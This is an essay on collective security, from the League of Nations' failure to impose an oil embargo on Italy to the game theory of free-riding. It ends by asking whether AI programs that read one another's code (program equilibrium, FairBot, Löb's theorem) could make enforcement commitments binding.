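# Could verifiable self-binding by AI systems make collective enforcement automatic?

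## What collective security promises and why it has failed to act

Collective security is an arrangement in which every member promises to act against any aggressor, including another member. Collective enforcement is the joint action that fulfills this promise, from trade sanctions to armed force. States have set up such arrangements and then, when an attack came, held back or waited for someone else to bear the burden. AI systems may be able to make the same promise in a form that states cannot, with each system showing the others the rule it will follow so that they can check it. Could a group of AI systems bind itself so firmly that enforcement follows an attack without any member deciding again whether to keep its word?

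Collective security differs from an alliance. Allies agree to help one another against an outsider, often one they could name when they signed, and they have no duty to act when one of them attacks another state. In a collective security pact, the future aggressor may be a member. No member knows when it signs whom it will have to punish, and the aggressor may turn out to be a friend it needs for some other purpose. The promise is attractive because it protects every member against every other, which is also much of the reason it is hard to keep.

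### The League of Nations and Italy

The League of Nations, founded in January 1920, was the first large attempt at such a pact. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, obliged members to take serious disputes to arbitration, to a court or to the League's Council before fighting. Under Article 16, as reproduced in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, a member that went to war anyway had "ipso facto" (by that very fact) committed an act of war against all the others, who undertook to cut off all trade and financial relations with it immediately. The wording on armed force was weaker, because the Council would only recommend what each government should contribute. Members also promised to help one another limit the losses from sanctions, and to support any member that the aggressor singled out for retaliation.

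Article 16 is close to automatic on paper, but the League's Assembly, where every member had a vote, weakened it on 4 October 1921 by adopting resolutions on how to apply it. Under the resolutions, reprinted in *Economic Sanctions*, a newspaper article in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, an attack did not by itself create a state of war and only entitled the other members to declare one. Each member had to decide for itself whether a breach had taken place. The Council would then recommend a starting date and a plan of measures, since the Assembly thought it impossible to settle the measures in detail beforehand, and some states might start late. Members could not neglect their duties under Article 16 without breaking the treaty, but a member came under those duties only once it had itself judged that there was a breach.

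Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow League member, in October 1935. The freedom to judge did little harm in this case, since the Council found against Italy on 7 October and some fifty governments agreed to act. The problem was the measures they chose. According to Ristuccia's economic study, *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, the sanctions took effect on 18 November, six weeks after the finding. Members stopped selling Italy arms, lending to it, buying its goods, and exporting to it certain war materials of which they were the main suppliers. They kept selling it oil, coal, pig iron and steel, although they had promised in Article 16 to cut off all trade.

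A proposal to close that gap came up on 2 November, but the League deferred it. In December the committee in charge postponed an oil embargo indefinitely, according to *Oil Embargo*, a press report in Papers Past. In January 1936 the League dropped the proposal, judging that it would probably not work. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, tried again on 2 March, but opponents inside the British and French cabinets stopped him. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May, and the League lifted the sanctions on 15 July.

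In *Collective failure*, the historian Strang (2024) gives several reasons why the League did not impose an oil embargo on Italy. An embargo might have provoked an Italian attack on League members. The French government preferred to keep its informal military alliance with Italy. The United States, which produced two-thirds of the world's oil, was outside the League, and its neutrality laws barred the president from joining an embargo. American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. The League's experts concluded in February 1936 that an embargo by members alone would only make Italy's purchases more difficult and expensive.

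It is still unclear whether an oil embargo would have changed the outcome. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that one would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. Ristuccia concluded in the working paper that a League embargo on crude oil would have failed without American help. But the published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006), found that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo, provided that it also covered oil residuals. The League may have failed partly because it lacked the means to stop Italy, and better ways for members to make promises to one another would not solve that problem.

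### Hesitation and free-riding

The rest was a failure of will, and here it helps to keep hesitation apart from free-riding, because they have different remedies.

Hesitation is the gap between what a member wants to promise before an attack and what it wants to do after one. Before an attack, making the promise takes little, and it may deter the aggressor, in which case nobody has to keep it. After an attack, deterrence has failed, and keeping the promise means sacrificing trade, money or lives, perhaps without restoring what the victim has lost. Eden told the House of Commons on 18 June 1936 that only military action could reverse the conquest, and that he knew of no government, certainly not his own, that was prepared to take it (Hansard, 1936). The Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, had said in 1934 that no sanction would work unless it meant war. He called this "a manifest truth" when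 a member of parliament put the remark to him on 2 March 1936, the day of Eden's oil proposal (Hansard, 1936).

A state guaranteeing a neighbour alone would feel the same temptation, but free-riding is possible only when several states are supposed to act, because it means benefiting from joint action without bearing a share of the burden. Ristuccia suggests that the sanctions, had they succeeded, might have warned Hitler that aggression would bring severe penalties. Every state in his path would then have benefited, including those that had risked nothing against Italy. The burden would have fallen much less evenly, since Eden expected Britain to bear the largest share of it in a Mediterranean war.

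His predecessor, Sir Samuel Hoare, had seen the difficulty before the invasion began. On 11 September 1935 he told the delegates at Geneva that the League was nothing apart from its members, and that if it failed, it would be because they lacked the will or the power to meet their obligations (Papers Past, *Collective Security*). He also set a condition for Britain's own part: "If risks for peace are to be run they must be run by all" (Taranaki Daily News, *British Stand*, 1935).

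There is little evidence that members free-rode in 1935. Ristuccia describes adherence to the sanctions as almost complete. He also corrects the economist Charles Kindleberger's account of small American firms making good profits by evading a League oil embargo, since the League never imposed one. Members mostly did their share of the less demanding measures, but none took on the risk of war, so we cannot tell which of them would have left it to the others. Hesitation is the better documented of the two failures. The evidence on free-riding mainly shows that it was feared, in Hoare's insistence that Britain should not be left to run the risks alone.

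### Commitment, credibility and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for both problems. A promise is credible when others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep it even when doing so hurts. A commitment is a promise backed by something that makes breaking it impossible, or worse for the promiser than keeping it. Self-binding means creating a commitment by removing or penalising one's own future options. For example, a government could deposit a large sum with a neutral bank, to be forfeited unless it joins sanctions within a week of an attack. This deliberately makes staying out a worse option for the government. An aggressor who knows about the deposit has more reason to believe the promise, and may decide not to attack.

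That deals with hesitation. For free-riding the standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without being able to hold the other to anything, whether to cooperate or to defect. For a pact, read cooperating as joining the enforcement and defecting as staying out. A player's payoff, with higher numbers better, depends on both choices:

| Player's own choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
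|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

These numbers follow if cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 3. Two cooperators then get 3 − 1 = 2 each, while a lone cooperator loses 1 and receives nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gains 1 more point by defecting (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 0 instead of −1 against a defector). So both defect and get 0, though they could have had 2 each. Even if they promise beforehand to cooperate, the payoffs are the same when they choose, so both still defect.

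Mutual defection here is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and the only one in this game leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would.

Unconditional self-binding does not solve the players' problem. If one player binds itself to cooperate no matter what, the other can safely free-ride, collecting 3 by defecting and leaving the bound player with −1. The first player needs a conditional commitment, a binding rule of the form "I do X if the others are bound to do Y". Suppose it binds itself to cooperate with a partner that is bound in the same way, and to defect against any other. The partner can then no longer collect 3. It gets at most 2 if it accepts the same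 bond and at most 0 if it does not.

Hoare's sentence about risks already had this conditional shape. As a commitment it lacked two things. Nothing held Britain to it, and Britain had no means of establishing whether France, say, was bound to anything at all. When every member says "I will if you will" and none can check, all of them can stay at home without having broken their word. (Nor is it enough to add penalties for members who stay out. Somebody has to pay for imposing those, and members may leave that cost to others too, which is called second-order free-riding.)

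### Showing the rule, and what "automatic" means

Governments have no good way to solve the checking problem. A treaty records what the ministers who agree to it intend, but different ministers, answering to their own voters, may be in office when an attack comes. According to Strang, the British cabinet backed sanctions in 1935 because it had concluded from by-elections that it would otherwise lose the coming general election, while senior leaders wanted above all to avoid a war with Italy. A French diplomat with access to every government file in London could have learned a great deal, but he could not have found a rule that fixed what Britain would do about oil sanctions the following March, because no such rule existed.

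The program that will produce an AI system's actions exists before the system acts, and another party can in principle copy it, read it and run it. If AI systems come to act for states or companies, or in some settings on their own account, each might open its program to the others. That program might commit the system to enforce against an aggressor, provided that every other member is running a program bound to do likewise. Programs that read one another's code are an established subject in game theory. The proposal is much less secure for large neural networks than for short programs, because a network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can simply read as instructions.

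The proposal needs enforcement to be automatic, meaning that no member makes a new decision between the trigger and the action. The trigger is the condition that obliges members to act once it is judged to be met. The League's enforcement was far from automatic. After the finding of 7 October 1935, its members still had to choose which goods to restrict, agree on a date and pass domestic laws, and they then repeatedly discussed whether to add oil until the war was nearly over. Members of an automatic pact would settle all of this when they joined. A program that later carries out the rule makes no new decision, provided the rule gives it no way to decline.

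Automatic enforcement can still take effect slowly. Strang estimated that the boycott of Italian goods would have needed roughly a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency, and starting it on the first day would not have changed that much. Automatic enforcement also still requires judgement, because someone or something has to establish that an attack has happened, and what counts as aggression is often disputed. But that judgement has to be separate from whether members still want to act. The resolutions of 1921 combined the two by making each member the judge of its own obligation. A reluctant government could have used this to avoid acting, although it was not the loophole that mattered in 1935.

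Enforcing sanctions can escalate a conflict. Eden defended ending sanctions by arguing that forcing Italy out would inevitably mean war in the Mediterranean, and that no one could say it would stop there. Strang likewise thinks that robust sanctions could have provoked a wider war. Even if the British position was shabby, this risk was a real consideration, and governments normally weigh such risks when a crisis arises. Members of an automatic pact would have to weigh them in advance, and write any exceptions they wanted into the rule before they knew who the aggressor would be.

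## Why members of a pact wait for others: a worked example

The Prisoner's Dilemma has two players, but a pact usually has more members. In a larger group, one member's absence may not change the outcome, and every member knows this. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects their incentives.

Ten members of a pact face an attack by an eleventh party, which may have signed the pact too. The members stop the attack if at least six of them act. Acting costs a member 2, whether or not the attack fails. Stopping it is worth 5 to every member, including those who did nothing, because all of them are safer once aggression has failed. They choose at the same time, and none can hold another to a promise. A member's payoff then depends on how many of the other nine act:

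| Member's own choice | Four or fewer others act | Exactly five others act | Six or more others act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Acting is the better choice only in the middle column, where the member supplies the missing sixth. In the other two columns, acting leaves the member 2 worse off. This is a free-rider problem but not a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which staying out is best whatever the others do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, free-rider problems can arise even where staying out is not always the better choice.

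Nobody acting is a Nash equilibrium, since a member who acted alone would lose 2 and not stop the attack. Exactly six members acting is also an equilibrium. Each of the six gets 3 and would get 0 by dropping out, because the attack would then succeed. Each of the other four gets 5 and would get only 3 by joining. No other number is stable. With one to five acting, the attack succeeds anyway, so each of them would do better by dropping out. With seven or more, any one of them could drop out and still be safe. The response promised in a collective security pact, with all ten members acting, is therefore not an equilibrium.

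There are 210 ways to pick six members out of ten, and each is an equilibrium in which those six act and the other four ride free. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) introduced this kind of game and showed that it is always an equilibrium for exactly the needed number to contribute. But the game doesn't determine which six act. Each member has to act in 126 of the 210 cases and rides free in the other 84, and it would prefer one of those 84.

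The members could write six names into the treaty. If everyone trusted the list, it would need no enforcement, because each named member would expect the other five to act and would gain by acting too. But ten governments would quarrel over the names, and the list would be fragile. Suppose a named member thinks each of the other five is 80 per cent likely to act, independently of the rest. The chance that all five act is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so acting brings an expected gain of about 1.6 at a cost of 2, and the member stays out. For acting to be worthwhile, it would have to think each of the others at least 83 per cent likely to act, and the other five face the same decision.

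### The chance of being decisive

Without a list, members who are alike have no basis for taking different roles. Suppose each acts with the same probability p, independently of the others. A member is decisive when exactly five of the other nine act. There are 126 ways to choose those five, so the chance of being decisive is 126 p⁵(1 − p)⁴. Acting raises the member's expected payoff by 5 times this chance and lowers it by 2, so acting is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 2/5.

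The chance never gets that high. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at about 0.26 when p = 5/9. Even then, a member who acts gives up 2 for an expected gain of 1.3. Each member therefore does better by staying out, whatever common level of participation the members expect, so the only equilibrium in which all ten behave alike is for nobody to act.

*Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) shows how this depends on group size when the threshold stays fixed. In the best equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each added member lowers the chance of success, and above a certain size the only equilibrium of this kind is for nobody to act. With the payoffs used here, that size is seven. A member's chance of being decisive peaks at 0.402 in a group of seven, just above the required 2/5, but at only 0.32 in a group of eight. Adding three potential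 helpers makes the pact weaker because each member has more reason to think the others can succeed without it.

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot. Each of the two sees that his failing would mean "the abandoning the whole project", while each of the thousand looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the others.

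The result depends on the stakes. If stopping the attack were worth 8 to each member, a 1/4 chance of being decisive would be enough to justify acting, and there would be an equilibrium with some participation as well as the one in which no one acts. An attack that threatens every member is therefore easier to answer than one on a distant country. Real governments, unlike the members in this example, differ in size, talk to one another and can see who has already acted.

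Members can still wait for one another even when they can see who has acted. If they choose one after another in a fixed order, and each choice is final, the first four can safely decline because they know the last six will then have to act. In a real crisis, however, a refusal is seldom final, and a government that declines on Monday can still join on Friday. Each government can therefore wait to see whether others will make up the six, and nothing in the example obliges any of them to stop waiting.

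### What the aggressor expects

The aggressor gains 10 if the attack succeeds and loses 20 if the members stop it. If the aggressor estimates the chance of being stopped at q, its expected gain is 10(1 − q) − 20q, or 10 − 30q, which is positive when q is below 1/3. An aggressor who has worked out the members' incentives will estimate that q is close to 0 and attack.

If each member decided by tossing a coin, six or more would act about 38 per cent of the time, which is enough to deter this aggressor. But the members cannot be relied on to act even that often. When the others are tossing coins, a member has only about a 25 per cent chance of being decisive, so it does better by staying out.

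If aggressors believed a pact's threat, its members would seldom have to carry it out, and when they didn't, they would be safe without losing the 2. The sociologist Pamela Oliver described the general pattern in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980). Rewards have to go to everyone who cooperates, so the total needed grows as more people cooperate, while punishments go only to those who don't and are never used if everyone does. But an aggressor that values the territory more highly, or underestimates the members, will attack anyway.

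### Punishing the members who stay out

An obvious remedy is to fine members who stay out. In the example, a fine of 3 would be enough. Staying out would then give 2 when the others stop the attack and −3 when they do not, so acting would be better in every column.

Somebody has to impose the fine, which between states could mean cutting off trade with a useful partner. Each member would rather leave that to the others, which is second-order free-riding. Price, Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Punitive sentiment as an anti-free rider psychological device*, describe the regress that follows, in which members must punish those who fail to punish, then those who fail to punish them, and so on. Rewards have the same weakness because, as Oliver pointed out, giving others an incentive to act is itself a public good, and so is open to free-riding. Providing the incentive can still be worthwhile for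 someone who would gain nothing by joining the action directly, and where it is not, a further incentive might make it so. Her example is the charity campaign that gives business leaders lunches and public thanks for pressing their employees to donate. Such chains exist, but somebody at the top has to want the result enough to start one.

In a 1986 computer simulation, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tried to stop the regress at the second level. Each of the twenty agents could commit an offence that gained it 3 points and lost every other agent 1 point. An agent that saw an offence could give up 2 points to make the offender lose 9, and could do the same to any agent it saw letting an offence pass. More successful agents had more copies in the next generation. Axelrod concluded that this second layer of punishment could prevent offences if the starting conditions were favourable.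 Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it for much longer. They found that the starting conditions did not matter in the long run, and that with Axelrod's own numbers the second layer failed most of the time.

People in experiments do better than this. Price and colleagues review studies in which participants paid to punish free-riders they were unlikely to deal with again. In a theoretical analysis, *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) also found that cooperation in sanctioning others can be surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in the original task. That is plausible when a sanction takes little effort, as when a government scolds an absent ally while staying at home itself, but it is less reassuring when the sanction is an embargo.

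Other proposals stop the regress by assuming it away or by having members pay for punishment in advance. *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation* assumes that anyone willing to punish free-riders automatically punishes non-punishers too. The model works because it leaves out free-riding at the third level, which, according to the article, would destabilise cooperation again. The article contrasts this with punishment funds that members pay into in advance. These are more stable but less efficient, since members pay without knowing whether there will be anyone to punish.

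### Repeated dealings and reputation

Members who expect to need one another again have a further reason to act. Suppose attacks come round after round, and all ten members act each time until somebody stays out, after which nobody ever acts again. A member who keeps acting gets 3 every round, while one who stays out gets 5 now and nothing later. Let d be the weight a member gives the next round relative to the present one, which reflects both the member's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Acting every round is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d), which is at least the 5 from staying out when d is at least 2/5.

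This figure is not demanding, so repetition can sustain a pact in principle. *Realism Versus Neoliberalism* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1991) reached a similar view with a game of states with no government above them. Collective security can be an equilibrium in that game, but not a strong one, meaning that a group of states might gain by deserting together. It may also rest on threats that no state would want to carry out when the time came.

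The threat in the example is consistent in theory, since nobody acting is an equilibrium, but it is hard to believe. If nine members act and one stays out, the nine still stop the attack. Punishing the tenth would mean giving up a pact worth 3 a round to each of them, so they would be tempted to forgive the tenth. According to *When Punishment Pays*, reciprocity works in pairs but breaks down in larger groups because members cannot retaliate against one defector without damaging everyone's cooperation.

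If acting costs 4, as it might against a major power, d has to be at least 4/5. A large war may well be the last round whoever wins, because a beaten aggressor may never threaten anyone again and a victorious one may destroy the pact. As d falls towards 0, members are back in the one-off game.

The victim may also lose its power to reciprocate. If it survives, it can reward the states that helped it and punish those that did not, but it can do neither once the aggressor has absorbed it. After Italy annexed Ethiopia in 1936, Ethiopia could not punish the League members that had kept selling Italy oil.

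Meanwhile, the prospect of future gains may make the aggressor bolder. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* presents a model in which winning a war today improves a state's position in every later contest. War becomes more likely as the future matters more, even though both sides have short-run reasons to settle. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) found support for a prediction of this kind in a laboratory experiment. These studies concern adversaries who might settle with each other, so they do not show how a pact's members would respond. In the example, though, lasting advantages from conquest make the aggressor harder to deter. If they are worth another 10, it attacks whenever it puts the chance of being stopped below 1/2, instead of 1/3.

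Reputation extends the effect of repeated dealings beyond the pact, because a government that deserts one partner may have trouble finding others. It works best when governments are tested often and their conduct is easy to judge. But attacks on pact members are rare, and a government that stays out can usually offer an excuse. If a pact deters every aggressor, its members never get to show that they would have acted. Anyone who shuns a deserter also gives up the gains from dealing with it, so each government has a reason to leave the shunning to others, which is second-order free-riding again.

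### A dominant enforcer

Thomas Hobbes's answer, in *Leviathan* (1651), was a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who broke the peace. A single powerful member might play this part in a pact. If it could stop the attack alone and lose only 2, it would do so out of self-interest, and the other nine would benefit without contributing. But if it had to bear all the losses that six members would otherwise share, it would lose 12 to gain 5, so it would hold back like the rest.

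An enforcer could ask the other members to contribute. *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which one leader could punish any follower, using money that followers had chosen to give. But followers can free-ride here too, by leaving others to fund the leader. In a pact, the enforcer may also be the aggressor or the aggressor's friend. Even members who want an enforcer may disagree about which one to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hobbes's solution, an absolute monarch, raises the stakes of that disagreement because the monarch can use unlimited power against opponents.

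### What a binding rule would have to change

In the example, one member's refusal leaves the other nine free to act as they would have done anyway. A member who expects at least six of them to act would get 3 by taking part and 5 by staying out, so it stays out. To change this, a binding conditional rule would have to make the others' obligation depend on that member's own, so that it would get 0 instead of 5 if it refused to join. Each member would then be in the same position as either of Hume's two neighbours.

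The rule would also have to take away the option of staying out once an attack had begun. A fine leaves that option open, and somebody has to collect it. A member that cannot stay out does not need to be punished, so the regress does not start. Its conduct also would not depend on whether the victim survived to help it in return. The rule would deter an aggressor only if the aggressor knew enough about it to put the chance of being stopped at 1/3 or more.

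The number of members the condition should require is harder to choose. If each is bound only when all ten are, a single refusal releases everyone. If six are enough, the members will argue again over which six will be bound.

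## How programs that read one another can make a promise binding

A rule that binds each member only if the others are bound is circular. If Britain is bound when France is, and France is bound when Britain is, the rule doesn't settle whether either country is bound. Computer programs can avoid this problem because one program can take the text of another as its input.

In a program game, each player of an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other program's text as input and outputs its player's action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only their own program, so it is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. As before, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3.

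### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004) named the idea in *Program Equilibrium* and gave its simplest example. His program compares the other player's program with its own text, character by character, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. This avoids the circularity because neither program has to predict what the other will do.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects, and nobody can get more than 0 against a defector. Defecting is tempting in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma because the other player's action stays the same, whereas here it depends on the program one submits. The arrangement works in a single encounter, while the repeated version of the pact needed members who cared enough about the next round.

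According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the economists McAfee and Howard each described such a program in the 1980s, before the idea had its name.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can get a payoff of at most 0, and can get it by submitting a program that always defects too. Readable programs make cooperation possible, but the players still have to coordinate on the better equilibrium.

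### Which bargains the programs can hold in place

Programs can sustain many outcomes besides cooperation by both players. A player's minimum is the most it can secure when the other player tries to keep its payoff as low as possible. In this game the minimum is 0, the payoff from defecting against a defector. Tennenholtz proved that the program equilibria of any finite game yield exactly the payoffs that players can reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and that give every player at least its minimum. Results of this kind are called folk theorems, after an older one about repeated games.

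The proof extends the copy test. The players choose a target and all submit the same program text, which lists each player's part in the target and, for each player, the actions the others can take to hold that player to its minimum. Each program plays its own part if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs take the listed actions against that player. The target gives every player at least its minimum, so no player gains by deviating alone. The construction works for any number of players.

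Suppose one player cooperates with probability x and the other with probability y. Their expected payoffs are 3y − x and 3x − y, and both are at least 0 as long as each player cooperates at least a third as often as the other. If the first always cooperates and the second does so half the time, they get 0.5 and 2.5. Programs can enforce that lopsided bargain as firmly as an equal one. The theorem doesn't determine which bargain the players will strike, and some of the bargains it permits are very bad.

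### Lawyers, advertisements and other devices

This kind of commitment doesn't need a computer. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) treats programs, contracts, newspaper advertisements and hired agents all as devices that choose a player's action in response to the other player's device.

A commitment device has to respond to the other player's device, not to the action that device ends up choosing. Kalai and colleagues illustrate why with two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each would have to be $50 below the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's action, they could both cooperate or both defect, and the commitments don't determine which. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no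 outcome satisfies both commitments. Kalai and colleagues therefore admit only devices that specify a definite response to every device the other player might use. For the shops, the newspaper or some legal body would have to reject the vague advertisements.

A pact can fail in the same way if each government promises only to match the other: "We will impose an embargo if you do." Each could instead promise to impose an embargo if the other has signed the same undertaking, a condition that depends on a past act anyone can check.

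Another of their examples is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they settle amicably. This arrangement works only because the lawyers know each other's type.

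Kalai and colleagues also extended the folk theorem for two players. In their model, the theorem holds even though each player may decline to commit and simply play the game, and the other player's device cannot detect which action it chose. The model also allows bargains that need a shared coin toss. For example, in one game, a player who fights while the other gives way gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. To average 5 each, the players have to toss a coin for who gives way. Their devices can carry out the toss jointly so that neither player can bias it. Kalai and colleagues caution that such devices are mathematical constructions and may not be natural in real life.

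### One extra space

The copy test in *Program Equilibrium* is fragile because it compares the programs' texts, so a single extra space makes two programs count as different. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The original program defects against the altered one, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves.

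Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". One could give each program a list of acceptable partners, but they object that someone would then have to work out beforehand, outside the program, who belongs on it.

Members of a pact could run identical programs more easily than strangers could, since they have to agree on a text anyway and could adopt one official file. But they would have to update every copy at the same moment. If one government installed a security fix on Tuesday and its partner on Wednesday, neither would be bound to the other in between. Governments that use different computers, or that won't run a foreign power's code, could not join at all. A more robust program would have to respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written.

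### Proving that the other program cooperates

The direct way to find out what a program does is to run it. But if two programs each begin by running the other, they enter an endless loop and neither produces an answer. A mathematical proof can establish what a program will output without running it.

Barasz and colleagues therefore studied a program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. They call it FairBot and credit the original result to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Their version searches only proofs of up to k characters, so it always finishes. The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for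 the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so statements about numbers can express facts about programs.

Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other, provided k is large enough, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. When Critch and colleagues asked about a hundred graduate students and faculty in computer science what the programs would do, around 95 per cent predicted defection. Defection seems likely because, to prove that the second program cooperates, the first apparently has to prove that the second will find a proof that the first cooperates, and so on without end, and no finite proof can contain an endless chain.

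Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let C be a statement in its language. Write S ⊢ C for "S proves C". Write □C for the statement, itself in the language of S, that a proof of C exists. Löb's theorem is:

If S ⊢ (□C → C), then S ⊢ C.

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove the statement "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C. This condition is not trivial, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that whatever it can prove is true.

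Let A be the statement that the first DUPOC cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. If we ignore the limit on proof length, the argument of Barasz and colleagues has four steps.

1. From the code, a proof of B makes the first program cooperate, and a proof of A makes the second cooperate. So □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof that both cooperate yields a proof of each half. So □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
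3. Putting these together, □(A and B) → (A and B). If a proof of mutual cooperation exists, there is mutual cooperation.
4. That is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in place of C. So S ⊢ (A and B).

A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists. Each program finds it and cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem replaces the endless chain with a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that means "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then the system can prove Ψ, and it can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Together these give a proof that both programs cooperate, which the programs find, and they cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what Ψ means. This argument is therefore a proof of Ψ, and it follows that both programs cooperate.

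Two DUPOCs are also a program equilibrium. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so a player facing DUPOC can get 2, 0 or −1, but never the 3 that makes defection tempting. An extra space in the code doesn't prevent cooperation, because the proof concerns what the other program does. Barasz and colleagues note that the two programs can be written in different programming languages and, within certain limits, can even use different formal systems.

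### Which way to place the burden of proof

CUPOD reverses DUPOC's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. It never defects against a cooperator, whereas DUPOC only avoids being exploited by a defector. But Critch and colleagues showed that two CUPODs with a large enough k defect against each other, because Löb's theorem applies to defection as well as cooperation. If a proof of mutual defection would cause both programs to defect, such a proof exists, and both CUPODs find it.

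Critch and colleagues suggest that two organisations may be getting along mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they let each other inspect how they make decisions while still prepared to defect on good evidence that the other will, their expectations of defection can become self-fulfilling. Before becoming transparent, they should each adopt a policy of cooperating only once they have established that the other side will. This advice is slightly uncomfortable for a pact, because a member's default towards anyone it cannot verify would be to do nothing.

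The limit on proof length also affects the outcome. Against a program that always defects, a CUPOD that can only consider proofs of up to ten characters cooperates, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

A variant called CIMCIC is the most relevant to members who wait for one another. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's, which is a weaker requirement than proving that the other will cooperate. Critch and colleagues proved that CIMCIC cooperates with another CIMCIC and with DUPOC. Neither program has to go first, so two CIMCICs do not get stuck waiting for each other.

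The result does not depend on certainty either. In another version, each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. The probability that both cooperate is then at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent when q is 95 per cent.

The practical difficulty is finding the proof. Trying every possible text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorems don't depend on the search order. If both programs happen to try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Members of a pact could exploit this by sending the proof along with the program, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Somebody must still be able to write a proof about the program, and DUPOC defects against a partner that would reliably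 cooperate if the partner's code is too tangled to analyse.

### Copying what the other program would do

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returned to running the other program, but used randomness to prevent an endless regress. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other player's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. He compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

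When two of these programs meet, the first cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise runs the second, which cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise runs the first, and so on. The chance that the chain is still going after n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0, so the programs halt with probability 1. The chain has 1/ε levels on average. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20, and only about 0.6 per cent of chains run beyond 100. The last level cooperates and every level above copies it, so both programs always cooperate.

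To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose that one player keeps Oesterheld's program and the other submits any program at all. Let q be the probability that this other program cooperates against Oesterheld's. His program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The player who submitted the other program receives 3 when Oesterheld's cooperates and gives up 1 when its own does, so its expected payoff is

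3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, the payoff rises with q, so the player does best by cooperating for certain, which gives 2. Submitting Oesterheld's program already gives 2, so the player gains nothing by switching. At exactly 2/3, the payoff is 2 whatever q is. Above 2/3, a program that always defects gets 3ε, which is more than 2, so the equilibrium no longer holds. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same bound for payoffs that are all 1 point higher.

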